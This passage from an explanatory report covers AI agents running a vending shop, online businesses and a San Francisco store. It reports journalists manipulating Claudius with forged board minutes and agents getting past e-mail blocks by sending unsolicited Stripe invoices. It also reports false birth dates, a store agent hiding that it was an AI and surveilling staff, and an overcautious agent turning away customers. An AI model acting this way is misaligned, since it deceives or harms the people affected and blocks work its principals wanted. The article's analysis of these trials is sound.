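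Petersson guesses that models trained as helpful assistants drift back toward that role when they talk mainly to each other, because their own messages crowd out everything else in the context window. The agents sometimes chatted all night, and staff found long exchanges about "eternal transcendence" in the morning. More forceful prompts eventually stopped this. Seymour also miscalculated in one message, where it gave revenue so far as $2,649.20, its target as $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.

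Clothius probably did better because it had its own job, which left Claudius free to focus on food and drinks. Seymour also seems to have benefited later from having a separate job. By mid-2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Seymour was developing new products such as a mystery box while Claudius handled daily requests, and Backlund said that Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low. The two still had trouble coordinating. By then they could buy from Amazon themselves, and Seymour once told Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after paying.

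### The newsroom trial

After Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick Claudius, the company offered the shop to a new group of testers. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the shop's three weeks in the newspaper's newsroom, starting in mid-November. Andon Labs installed a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty and on a camera that the reporter Joanna Stern had fixed to the top. Stern also received the goods, stocked the shelves and recorded the inventory. The agent started with $1,000.

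The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It refused to order PlayStations, cigarettes or underwear while only a handful of people were in its Slack channel. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. After hours and more than 140 messages, investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, Claudius cut every price to zero.

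Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the article's headline puts the loss in the hundreds, perhaps because the journalists returned the PlayStation. Stern had to approve every purchase in this version, but this did not protect the shop's money, presumably because she was more interested in seeing what Claudius would do.

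After a week, Andon Labs switched to the phase two setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without approval. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long then produced a document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales.

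Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like fraud. Seymour told Claudius to accept no instructions until one of four named people had confirmed the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. That may explain part of the collapse. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

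### Customers who try to exploit a seller

In both versions, Claudius refused at first, and the second time it recognized the forgery. But it had no reliable way to end the argument. A human shop manager who received strange board minutes could call the owner, or stop answering and go home, but Claudius kept replying, and each reply gave Long another chance. Seymour's check was also weak, since the four people it named were apparently newsroom staff, who stood to get free snacks.

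A seller that will talk to everyone for as long as they like gives dishonest customers many chances to get free goods. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 70 people try five times each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^350, or about 97%. If the agent can change every price at once, one success can lower prices for every customer.

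The same problem appeared in other offices. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that customers usually tried to trick each of its agents several times a day. Some copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent received only names from the software, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. The company lost nothing because a person still had to complete the purchase. During the vote on a name for Claudius's chief executive, an Anthropic employee convinced Claudius that people had elected a colleague called Mihir to the job itself. The experimenters had to step in to restore Seymour.

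A normal shop would face this kind of attack less often than the newsroom trial suggests. Anthropic wanted the journalists to look for weaknesses, and nobody risked a job or a lawsuit. Forging board minutes to get free goods from a real company would be fraud. But the journalists had little to gain beyond snacks and a story, while an agent that sold laptops to strangers online would attract people with stronger motives. Ordinary software, such as a minimum price the agent can't change or a proper check of a customer's identity, can also provide some protection even if a customer persuades the agent.

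A later agent was better at resisting improper requests. Lichtenberg reports that in 2026 about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent meant to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that told it to treat a request as official. One rejected letter is weak evidence of progress, however, because Claudius had also refused the newsroom's first requests in the earlier trial and gave way only after long pressure. Vendo had more trouble with the volume of ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

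### Could humans hardly do better?

In June 2026, Petersson said that the machine at Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. The weekly profits from October 2025 support his first claim. The founders also told Latent Space that most of the leading AI labs now have a vending machine run by a version of Claudius, so it evidently works well enough for them to keep it.

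But there is little evidence on how Claudius compares with a human. Anthropic and Andon Labs have not reported a trial in which a person ran the same machine, and the published results for Anthropic's shop stop in December 2025. The newsroom trial used the same generation of models and took place after the profitable weeks had begun. A similar setup gave away its stock in the newsroom while Claudius was making money at Anthropic from customers who had largely stopped trying to trick it.

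The published profit may also leave out some costs. Anthropic does not say whether its figures include model usage, staff time spent checking purchases, or the work of fixing problems Claudius got into. These costs matter because the business is tiny. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven office machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people. Even at a 40% margin, about what the stress balls earned, those sales would leave about $5,600 to cover all other costs.

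But Petersson also told Latent Space that models were still "way worse" than a human would be in the Vending-Bench simulation. Both statements can be true, because an office refrigerator leaves little room for a skilled manager to earn more. Suppose a machine sells $500 worth of goods a month and the agent earns a 30% margin, or $150. A manager who raised the margin to 40% would add $50, which pays for less than two hours of work at $30 an hour. After wages, humans may well earn no more than the agent, even if they make better decisions.

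If better management is worth only $50 a month, the model and its human helpers must also cost less than that, and a simple program that reorders whatever has sold might do nearly as well. A rule-based program beat most of the agents that Shi and colleagues tested. Petersson's claim is plausible for a friendly office with people ready to help, but he hasn't shown that the agent is the cheapest way to run the machine. For a shop whose customers are determined to cheat it, the newsroom trial is strong evidence against the claim, at least for the models of late 2025.

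### What made the task manageable

Claudius didn't have to find customers, because they worked in the building, passed the refrigerator every day and could all see the same Slack channel. Many also enjoyed dealing with an AI shopkeeper, and some of the revenue surely came from the novelty. Andon Labs chose an office partly because it expected vandals to damage a machine in a public place. An ordinary shop would have to pay for a good location, and its customers might be more likely to take items from an unlocked refrigerator without paying.

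Claudius's customers also did much of the work of choosing products by telling it what they wanted. A normal vending operator has to guess what people will buy, pay for it and throw away what doesn't sell. Once Claudius could send payment links, it could collect the money before ordering. For a prepaid special order, it needed only to find the item, add a margin to the full cost and quote a realistic delivery date, and the required research helped with these steps. Prepayment removes most of the risk in buying stock, but it works only with customers who are willing to wait.

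The storeroom held only about 30 of each product, so Claudius couldn't easily tie up much money in snacks or drinks that nobody wanted. The metal cubes led to large losses because they were expensive for their size. Customers also gave quick feedback and often explained it. An agent might have taken weeks to work out from weak sales alone why Coke Zero wasn't selling, but a customer told Claudius that the same drink was free a few steps away. Claudius ignored the advice, even though it had the explanation. Andon Labs also found that reminders about profit from its staff or well-meaning customers helped keep an agent on track. These reminders are human interventions, even when they come from customers.

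The office was in one respect harder than an ordinary vending site, because customers could haggle with Claudius over Slack, which they can't do with most vending machines. Without Slack, Claudius would have had no discounts to argue about, but it would also have lost the special orders that, according to Backlund, drove most of the interest in the shop.

People also supplied labor that the shop may not have paid for. The phase one prompt included an hourly charge for restocking, but Stern stocked the newsroom's machine for free, and Anthropic thanks two people for keeping the machines in their offices stocked. Whether a small shop makes money can depend on such help. The example shop that sells 400 cans a month loses $40 if it pays for restocking and its site, but makes $180 if both are free.

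## Finding customers and selling online

Claudius's customers worked in the building and told it what they wanted. An online business starts with no customers, so an agent has to find strangers and persuade some of them to pay. Agents made a few real sales this way in 2026, but they lost money in all three of the trials that followed them most closely.

### Why strangers are harder to sell to

An agent that serves existing customers gets a lot of feedback from them. When Claudius charged too much for Coke Zero, someone told it why the drink wasn't selling. An agent selling to strangers online gets much less, because most people never visit its website and those who leave after ten seconds don't say why. It sees only a few numbers, mainly impressions (how often an ad appeared on someone's screen), clicks and purchases. The conversion rate, the share of visitors or clicks that end in a purchase,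 is often only a few percent, so even a good offer gets long runs of visitors who buy nothing.

With few visitors, an agent learns slowly from its results. Suppose one version of a sales page converts 2% of its visitors and another converts 4%. The second earns twice as much from the same traffic. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs about 1,100 visitors to each version. A new site with 20 visitors a day would take nearly four months to get them.

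The business also has to attract visitors, and each channel requires money or trust. Search ads cost money for every click, whether or not anyone buys. Posting on forums and social networks is free, but moderators and members tend to distrust newcomers who are selling something. E-mail works best with people who asked to receive it. A human founder can usually start with friends, former colleagues and an account with a few years of ordinary posts, while an agent typically starts with no contacts or posting history.

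Many platforms also try to keep automated accounts out. They set captchas (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), look for browsing that seems mechanical, and ask for a phone number or a date of birth. They have good reason to, since spammers use automated accounts, but the same checks stop an agent selling a legitimate product.

*Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default* (Rijo, 2026) describes a connector between Claude and the software of Supermetrics, a marketing-data company. Claude drafts the campaigns, which stay paused until a person approves them. More than 6,000 customers have used the connector since February 2026. These companies have things that an agent running a business alone would lack: existing products, presumably advertising accounts in good standing, and a person who decides whether to spend the money.

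### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most informative test so far is Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. For each one, the agent had to think of an idea, build a website, advertise it and sell to real customers.

They ran on Andon Labs' platform, Pion. The company released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list, describing it in a passage quoted by Slashdot as "an agent designed to run any company fully autonomously". Pion gives persistent agents access to e-mail, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computer. Andon Labs said that outside users could run far more experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could alone.

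According to Faisal, each business in MMM-Bench had a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe payment account, web hosting, a browser and e-mail. The agents could also create sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The experiment's ban on cold outreach prevented spam, but it also removed one of the few ways to reach customers almost for free. Building an audience or ranking well in search results usually takes months, and the agents had just over three days. That left advertising, and all twelve sales came through Google Ads. The delivery rule excluded most goods that a seller would have to make to order or ship across the country.

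The start date probably mattered too. The businesses opened on Cyber Monday, November 30, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping in the United States. More people were looking for things to buy, but more companies were also bidding for their attention.

The table combines the results that Andon Labs gives for each business with the revenue figures in Faisal's report.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
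|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |
| All fifteen businesses | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $183 | $18 to $503 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. A model that spent nothing would have ranked even higher. Profit is a reasonable way to rank businesses, but over such a short period it mostly rewards not spending.

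### How the three models behaved

Astra's lack of sales was partly the result of its own choices. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, so it could not use some tools, and it filed 21 requests for human help in an experiment that allowed none. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

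Andon Labs says that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." But the company also thinks that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data, as 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports. The small advertising budget supports that view, because Astra stopped long before it could know whether its ideas were bad. If it paid about $2.64 per click, which is roughly what Fable seems to have paid, the $65 spent on each business brought in around 25 visitors. Even a page that sells to 4% of its visitors has more than a one-in-three chance of selling nothing to 25 people.

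Astra's caution may still have saved money. Four of its five businesses lost less than $100, and a founder who expects an idea to fail should stop paying for ads. But an owner who wanted a working company by the end of the week would have learned almost nothing from the five attempts.

Fable sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316) and funeral programs printed or prepared the same day ($338). Both products suit the rules of the experiment because their buyers need something specific, search for it by name, and can't wait a week. An agent is much more likely to sell to these buyers than to people it would have to persuade to want the product.

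Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. It also entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms twice, and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Whether an agent can truthfully complete such a form is partly a legal question.

Despite its independence, Neon made only one sale, and its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,410 to get it. Fable spent about $1,711 and made eleven sales, or one for every $156. Since the two spent similar amounts, the difference probably came from what they offered and how they advertised it, but one sale is too few to tell which mattered more.

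### What it costs to win a customer

Whether advertising pays depends on three numbers. For each click,

profit per click = conversion rate × contribution margin − cost per click.

The contribution margin here excludes the cost of the ad, which the last term covers. If a product has a contribution margin of $50 per sale and 2% of clicks end in a purchase, each click is worth $1 on average, so the seller makes money only if clicks cost less than $1.

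The published totals allow a rough estimate of Fable's cost and revenue per click. Faisal reports that Fable converted 1.7% of its clicks into sales, so its eleven sales imply about 647 clicks. Revenue of $698 and a loss of $1,013 imply total spending of $1,711. If all of that went on ads, each click cost about $2.64. The average sale brought in $63.45, so each click brought in about $1.08, for a loss of about $1.56 per click.

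This calculation assumes that the 1.7% covers all five businesses, that no customer got a refund, and that the goods cost nothing to produce. The assumption about spending is certainly slightly wrong. Astra's businesses lost an average of $24 more than they spent on ads, presumably because they also paid for things like web addresses. If Fable's businesses had the same extra costs, its clicks cost about $2.46 each.

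Faisal gives about 4% as the typical conversion rate for human-run businesses. At that rate, the same 647 clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,642 of revenue, and Fable would have lost around $70 instead of $1,013. Because the 1.7% figure is rounded, the loss could have been anywhere from about $20 to $115. Fable needed a rate of roughly 4.2% to break even.

The low rate is unlikely to be bad luck. If Fable's true conversion rate had been 4%, the chance of eleven sales or fewer would have been only about one in a thousand. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because its sites were at most three days old, while the typical rate presumably includes businesses that have had years to collect reviews and improve their pages. A human founder with a new site might not have reached 4% either, but MMM-Bench did not include a human founder for comparison.

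Fable's businesses also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Subtracting the revenue of the two main products from Fable's total leaves about $44 for the other five sales, which came from Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow. The next table estimates each business's spending by adding its loss to its revenue, then shows how many sales at the same average price would have covered that spending.

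| Business | Sales | Revenue | Estimated spending | Spending per sale | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk (energy-code reports) | 4 | $316 | $450 | $113 | 6 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $338 | $841 | $421 | 5 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $44 | $325 | $65 | 37 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | n/a | n/a |

Rescheck Desk came closest to making money. It charged an average of $79 and needed two more sales from the same advertising to cover its trading costs. Two of its four customers could have provided these by ordering again without clicking another ad, since a builder who needs one report may well need another.

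The funeral business paid far more to acquire each customer and is less likely to get repeat business soon. But it charged an average of $169, so three more sales would have covered its loss. Both businesses were within a few sales of breaking even, which gives some support to Andon Labs' view that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

The two cheapest products had a more basic problem, because their five sales averaged about $9. At $2.64 per click, Fable would have needed to convert 30% of visitors just to pay for the ads, far more than better wording on the page could achieve. It should have raised the price, found a cheaper source of visitors or dropped the idea. An agent can calculate this before spending anything, because it sets the price and can get an estimate of the cost per click from the advertising platform.

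Learning from visitors is also expensive. Comparing two versions of a page with 1,100 visitors each, as in the earlier example, would cost about $5,800 at Fable's price per click. Each business had $1,000, enough for fewer than 400 visitors, so it had to rely mainly on good judgment about products and prices. Experience with similar businesses would help, and a language model has read about many of them, but Fable's choice of products suggests that it applied this knowledge unevenly.

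None of these figures includes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400 of model time in 72 hours. If the agents in MMM-Bench cost the same per hour, running all fifteen businesses would have cost around $6,400, more than twice their combined trading loss. The actual cost could be much lower or higher, because the models and workloads differed. But at about $400 per business, two more sales would not have made Rescheck Desk profitable.

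### An agent without a working channel

MMM-Bench's agents could buy ads. In an earlier 24-hour trial, run by Bottleneck Labs in July 2026, an agent had a product and money but couldn't reach anyone. The agent, Saul, ran on GPT 5.6 Sol, and its product was an iPhone app called GutCheck. Saul had full control of its own computer, $350 split between a bank account and a virtual card, an email address and unlimited model usage.

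Saul began sensibly by checking the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It found several things to improve in the code but decided its time was better spent finding users. But Bottleneck Labs reports that Saul could not post on the discussion site Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products. Login errors kept it from creating ads with Apple and Meta.

The agent then tried to raise its sales numbers by paying people to become customers. On TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps, it set up a campaign for 50 testers at $99.50 and gave them an incentive to pay for GutCheck. Such purchases can increase recorded sales, but they lose money and don't show whether anyone wants the product.

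Saul also had trouble paying for the testers. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and Saul could not get the security code it needed. After its session with the virtual card company expired, it logged back in with the wrong e-mail address and found an empty wallet. Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested the card system well enough. A human founder would have had the same trouble with the card, but could have used a personal one.

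Saul also sent many e-mails to people who had signed up to test early versions of the app. Its most successful approach was to contact a person with standing in a community. It e-mailed Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum, and he agreed within a few hours. When a check for automated visitors blocked Saul from posting, Roberts posted the message at its request.

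That episode shows a way around the problem of trust, but it depends on the goodwill of busy people. Roberts gave the agent an account that the forum accepted and a name its members knew, neither of which the agent could get by itself. Agents can ask for such favors with little effort, and if thousands of them did, people in his position would presumably stop answering.

In the last twelve hours, Saul changed the app's price six times. It started with a reasonable offer of $4.99 a year for people who already knew the product, cut the price within hours, and finally made the app free. With so few visitors, it couldn't tell whether any of these prices was too high. A lower price can raise the conversion rate, but it doesn't attract people who have never heard of the app.

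The agent also lost three hours when its browser used up the computer's memory and froze the system, and it never noticed the cause. By the end of the day, its cash had fallen by $99.50, the price of the testers, and it had gained five users. It had spent about $20 per new user on a product that Saul had offered at $4.99 a year. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so most of the rest was presumably model usage.

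### Seven agents and eleven visitors

In Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial, published in September 2026, each agent ran on a different model and had to come up with its own business. The agents had better web tools than Saul, including a browsing tool that was supposed to handle captchas, and each had its own bank account, Stripe account and email address.

In 72 hours, the agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. According to Bottleneck Labs, their paid ads appeared 76 times in total, and their sites had 11 genuine visitors. No one bought anything. The only recorded payment was $5 that one agent paid itself.

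The seven businesses lacked revenue mostly because they had only eleven visitors between them. At a 4% conversion rate, that would produce less than half a sale on average, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether the products were any good. Fable's businesses got about 647 clicks in a similar time, but Fable spent as much as $1,711 on ads, while the seven agents together spent only about $360 on everything other than model usage.

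Most agents tried e-mail or waited for customers. An agent running on Grok 4.5 chose to sell résumé rewriting, reasoning that "people pay for that pain point immediately." It collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from the discussion site Hacker News and sent them offers of a free keyword check and a paid rewrite. Some recipients asked it to stop. One started a public thread to ask whether others were getting the same messages, and reported receiving about three a day.

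Quinn, an agent running on Qwen 3.8, had a better idea. Its service, CodeProbe, checked public software projects for problems, and Quinn sent their owners free reports in the hope of selling them a fuller audit. One developer agreed to post about it in exchange for a free audit and wrote that he found it useful. But Quinn sent so many messages that its e-mail provider blocked its account. Quinn then bought a subscription to a second provider and sent another 113 e-mails before that provider blocked it too.

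Quinn then noticed that Stripe automatically e-mails invoices to customers and that these e-mails did not count toward its limits. It sent 50 invoices, each for between $49 and $599 and totaling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything. Quinn considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action." The Grok agent used the same workaround to send $81 worth of invoices, bringing the total to $12,431. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and voided all the invoices.

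Both agents treated the limit on e-mails as a technical obstacle. It would have made more commercial sense to conclude that almost nobody wanted to hear from them. If one e-mail in a thousand had led to a sale, the seven agents would have made about three sales. They made none, and sending more e-mails would mainly have produced more complaints. Spam also harms the sender's business, because mail providers start blocking its address and it gets a bad reputation.

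Saul took part again, this time offering to fix a company's web page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages, got no replies, and then tried to buy exposure. Twenty messages are too few to show that a service can't sell, but they are a more proportionate test than thousands.

Nearly all the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and the one running on Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. The agents had almost no visitors, so they had nothing to wait for. Waiting can be sensible when a business has ads running or orders on the way, and a sleeping agent costs little. A human founder with two idle days might have phoned potential customers or asked an acquaintance for an introduction.

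At Fable's average of $63.45 per sale, the seven businesses would have needed 45 sales to cover their $2,800 of model usage, before spending anything on ads. An agent that spends its working time searching for a free way to reach customers can easily spend more on model usage than a modest ad campaign would have cost.

### Companies that are said to run themselves

While these trials were losing money, several start-ups were promoting the idea of an autonomous online company. The best known is Polsia, founded by Ben Cera, whose surname Fortune gives as Broca. Its agents build websites, write ads and send e-mails for its users' businesses. According to Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026), Polsia raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation, with its founder as the only employee.

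Polsia has paying customers, but most of them pay for Polsia itself rather than buying from the companies its agents run. According to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, a user pays $50 a month for Polsia to run a business and gives up 20% of that business's revenue. Cera said in the interview that Polsia was earning at a rate of almost $800,000 a year less than two months after launch. By the time of Warner's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, that rate was $10 million.

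A run rate scales recent revenue, often a single month's, up to a year. At $10 million a year, Polsia would take in about $833,000 a month. Roughly 16,700 users paying $50 a month would produce that amount even if their businesses sold nothing. Polsia's income from its 20% share of their sales would be more informative, because it depends on how much the businesses sell. A business would need $250 in monthly sales for that share to match the subscription fee.

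Cera told Warner that about half of new users leave in the first month, and that part of the revenue, such as payments for web addresses, does not recur. Suppose 1,000 people join in one month and pay $50,000, which is an annual run rate of $600,000. If half of them leave after that month, the rest all stay and nobody new joins, actual revenue over twelve months is $325,000. Polsia can make up the difference by attracting new users, but then its income depends more on people's interest in starting an AI-run business than on the results of those businesses.

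Cera explains the early departures by saying that many people sign up just to look around. That is fair, but it also means that some of the income comes from novelty. When Warner suggested that few of the companies on the platform were making big money, Cera did not dispute it, but replied that less than 10% of stores on the e-commerce platform Shopify are profitable and that three companies he had built himself in 2025 made nothing. Most new businesses do struggle, whoever runs them, which is a reason for patience but not evidence that the agents can find customers.

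Polsia itself does not run autonomously either. Cera makes decisions for it, and he told Fortune (2026) that he relies on outside people, such as a team at an infrastructure company and a lawyer. When Fortune's reporter expressed skepticism about start-ups' revenue claims in general, Cera answered that how active Polsia's users were gave the revenue some stability.

Other companies have so far offered descriptions or plans. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises a platform that creates a company from one prompt, with an agent that "maximizes revenues while trying to avoid bankruptcy with no human intervention", but gives no earnings. Skyfall AI, a lab with 25 researchers, announced in July 2026 that it was looking for a small software company to buy and make fully autonomous. This could be a useful experiment because the agents would start with paying customers, but it would not show that they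 could have found those customers themselves.

The twelve sales in MMM-Bench are better evidence than any of these claims. Andon Labs published a result for each business, all of them losses, and the buyers paid for a report or a printed program rather than a chance to own an AI-run company. However, the revenue is unaudited, and Andon Labs has a commercial interest in Pion.

Some agents sell mainly to people curious about agents. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person set up its accounts and gave it a prepaid card, but Tally decides what to sell, what to charge and where to look for customers. Its main product is a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Tally works in a few scheduled sessions a day and keeps its memory in text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and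 pretending to be human.

By the end of the second day, it had attracted 24 visitors and two followers on the social network Bluesky, and had sold nothing. It needs to sell 257 copies of the guide to reach its target with that product alone. That would take about 6,400 visitors at a conversion rate of 4%, or about 15,000 at Fable's 1.7%. Its whole budget would buy 38 clicks at the price Fable seems to have paid, so nearly all of those visitors would have to come from unpaid sources.

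Two days is too short a time to judge Tally's chances. But Tally found another AI that sold similar kits for agents and had been running its business in public for about 200 days, still with no revenue according to its site. Tally recorded this as evidence of the main risk in its plan, decided not to change the plan yet, and listed alternatives to consider on day 14.

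## Running a physical store and a café with human staff

A shop on a busy street has to pay rent and staff wages even if nobody comes in, whereas an online business pays for each click. In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

### The shop on Union Street

Andon Labs wrote of the leading models that "running vending machines is too easy for them now", in an announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the affluent Cow Hollow neighborhood. The rent is $7,500 a month, and Andon Labs obtained the permits itself, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The company then gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and instructed it to open a store there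 and run it at a profit.

Luna ran on Claude. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives the version as Sonnet 4.6, while *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) gives it as Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs may have changed models. The agent watches the shop through security cameras and works by e-mail and phone. It made Andon Market a boutique selling art prints, books, games, candles and artisan food. The store's website describes it as "the most human kind of store". Luna also designed the logo, picked the music, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

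Some of the buying was sensible. Luna took work from local artists on consignment, which normally means that the shop pays the artist only after a piece sells. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that one artist, Melissa Ayr, negotiated directly with Luna over which pieces it would show and on what terms.

The rest of the stock was odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which carries a New York Times reporter's account of an April visit, lists two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many sizes and scents. Nothing had a price tag, the windows were empty, and there was no sign outside. Axios' reporter thought shoppers could find most of the goods on Amazon. Luna also kept reordering products that didn't sell, according to The Hustle's August article *What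 happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

Luna held its prices better than Claudius had. A customer named Elliot Lee jokingly tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins, without success. But one customer was a much milder test than the newsroom of 70 journalists Claudius had faced.

To buy something, a customer picks up a corded telephone and tells Luna what they want, and Luna totals the bill on an iPad. An SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, visited in September and asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. A human clerk was standing nearby, but the shop's rules did not let him make the sale. The reporter found the process more laborious than self-checkout.

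### Hiring people who don't know who is hiring

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants remotely and hired two people, Felix and Kaia. A third joined later. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, it withheld this when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring someone. It was probably right, since many people would hesitate to work for a language model. But that is also why the information matters to applicants, who need to know before taking a job who will set their shifts, watch them on camera and hear their complaints. Anyone who accepted would have found out soon enough, and the shop would have gained little if they then quit.

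The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the shop as an incident in its public record of harm caused by AI. The entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), cites Luna's monitoring of staff, its false statements about its own actions, and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

Luna also set pay, and the magazine SUCCESS reports that it paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, nobody can tell from the rates alone whether the cause was bias, experience or negotiation. A human manager with three employees would still be expected to notice the pattern and have a reason for it.

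The same article says Luna saw an employee on camera checking a phone during a slow hour, then changed the employee handbook. Luna was much less strict about keeping the shop open. It forgot to schedule anyone for the second day of business, according to the personal-finance site Moneywise, and later granted days off even when that meant closing the shop. It offered to lend money to one employee and, according to The Hustle, came close to breaking labor law.

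### The first dismissal

Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the employee it later dismissed, according to TechFeed. Under the handbook's rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and took no action on the other eleven.

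*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. When the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, Luna wrote back "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to a store while nobody else was in the shop.

Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further for months. The handbook had dropped out of its working memory, so it had stopped applying its own rules. Andon Labs finally told it to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a member of the company's staff explained that they had already held formal talks with the employee in person, without success, according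 to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of Time magazine's report. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out in July. Luna had advised that someone should do it in a conversation.

Andon Labs calls this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. It admits that Luna needed a nudge, but most of the decision came from that nudge. The company identified the problem, pointed to the relevant rules and asked a leading question. Luna's first recommendation was reasonable given the information it had, because a formal warning was the next step in the handbook. The outcome changed because of in-person conversations that Luna had no information about. An agent that manages people through e-mail and cameras will often lack this kind of information.

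Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports Andon Labs' position that people step in only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Forgetting a lateness policy is neither, so Andon Labs went beyond its own rule when it intervened in this case. Without that human intervention, the employee might well have stayed.

The company later replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones also chose dismissal, and weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests that current models can judge a clear case once someone presents it to them. Noticing the problem in the third week is harder for a manager, and the replay couldn't test that because it began with the problem already identified.

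Luna was then too quick to fill the vacancy. The candidate it recommended was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

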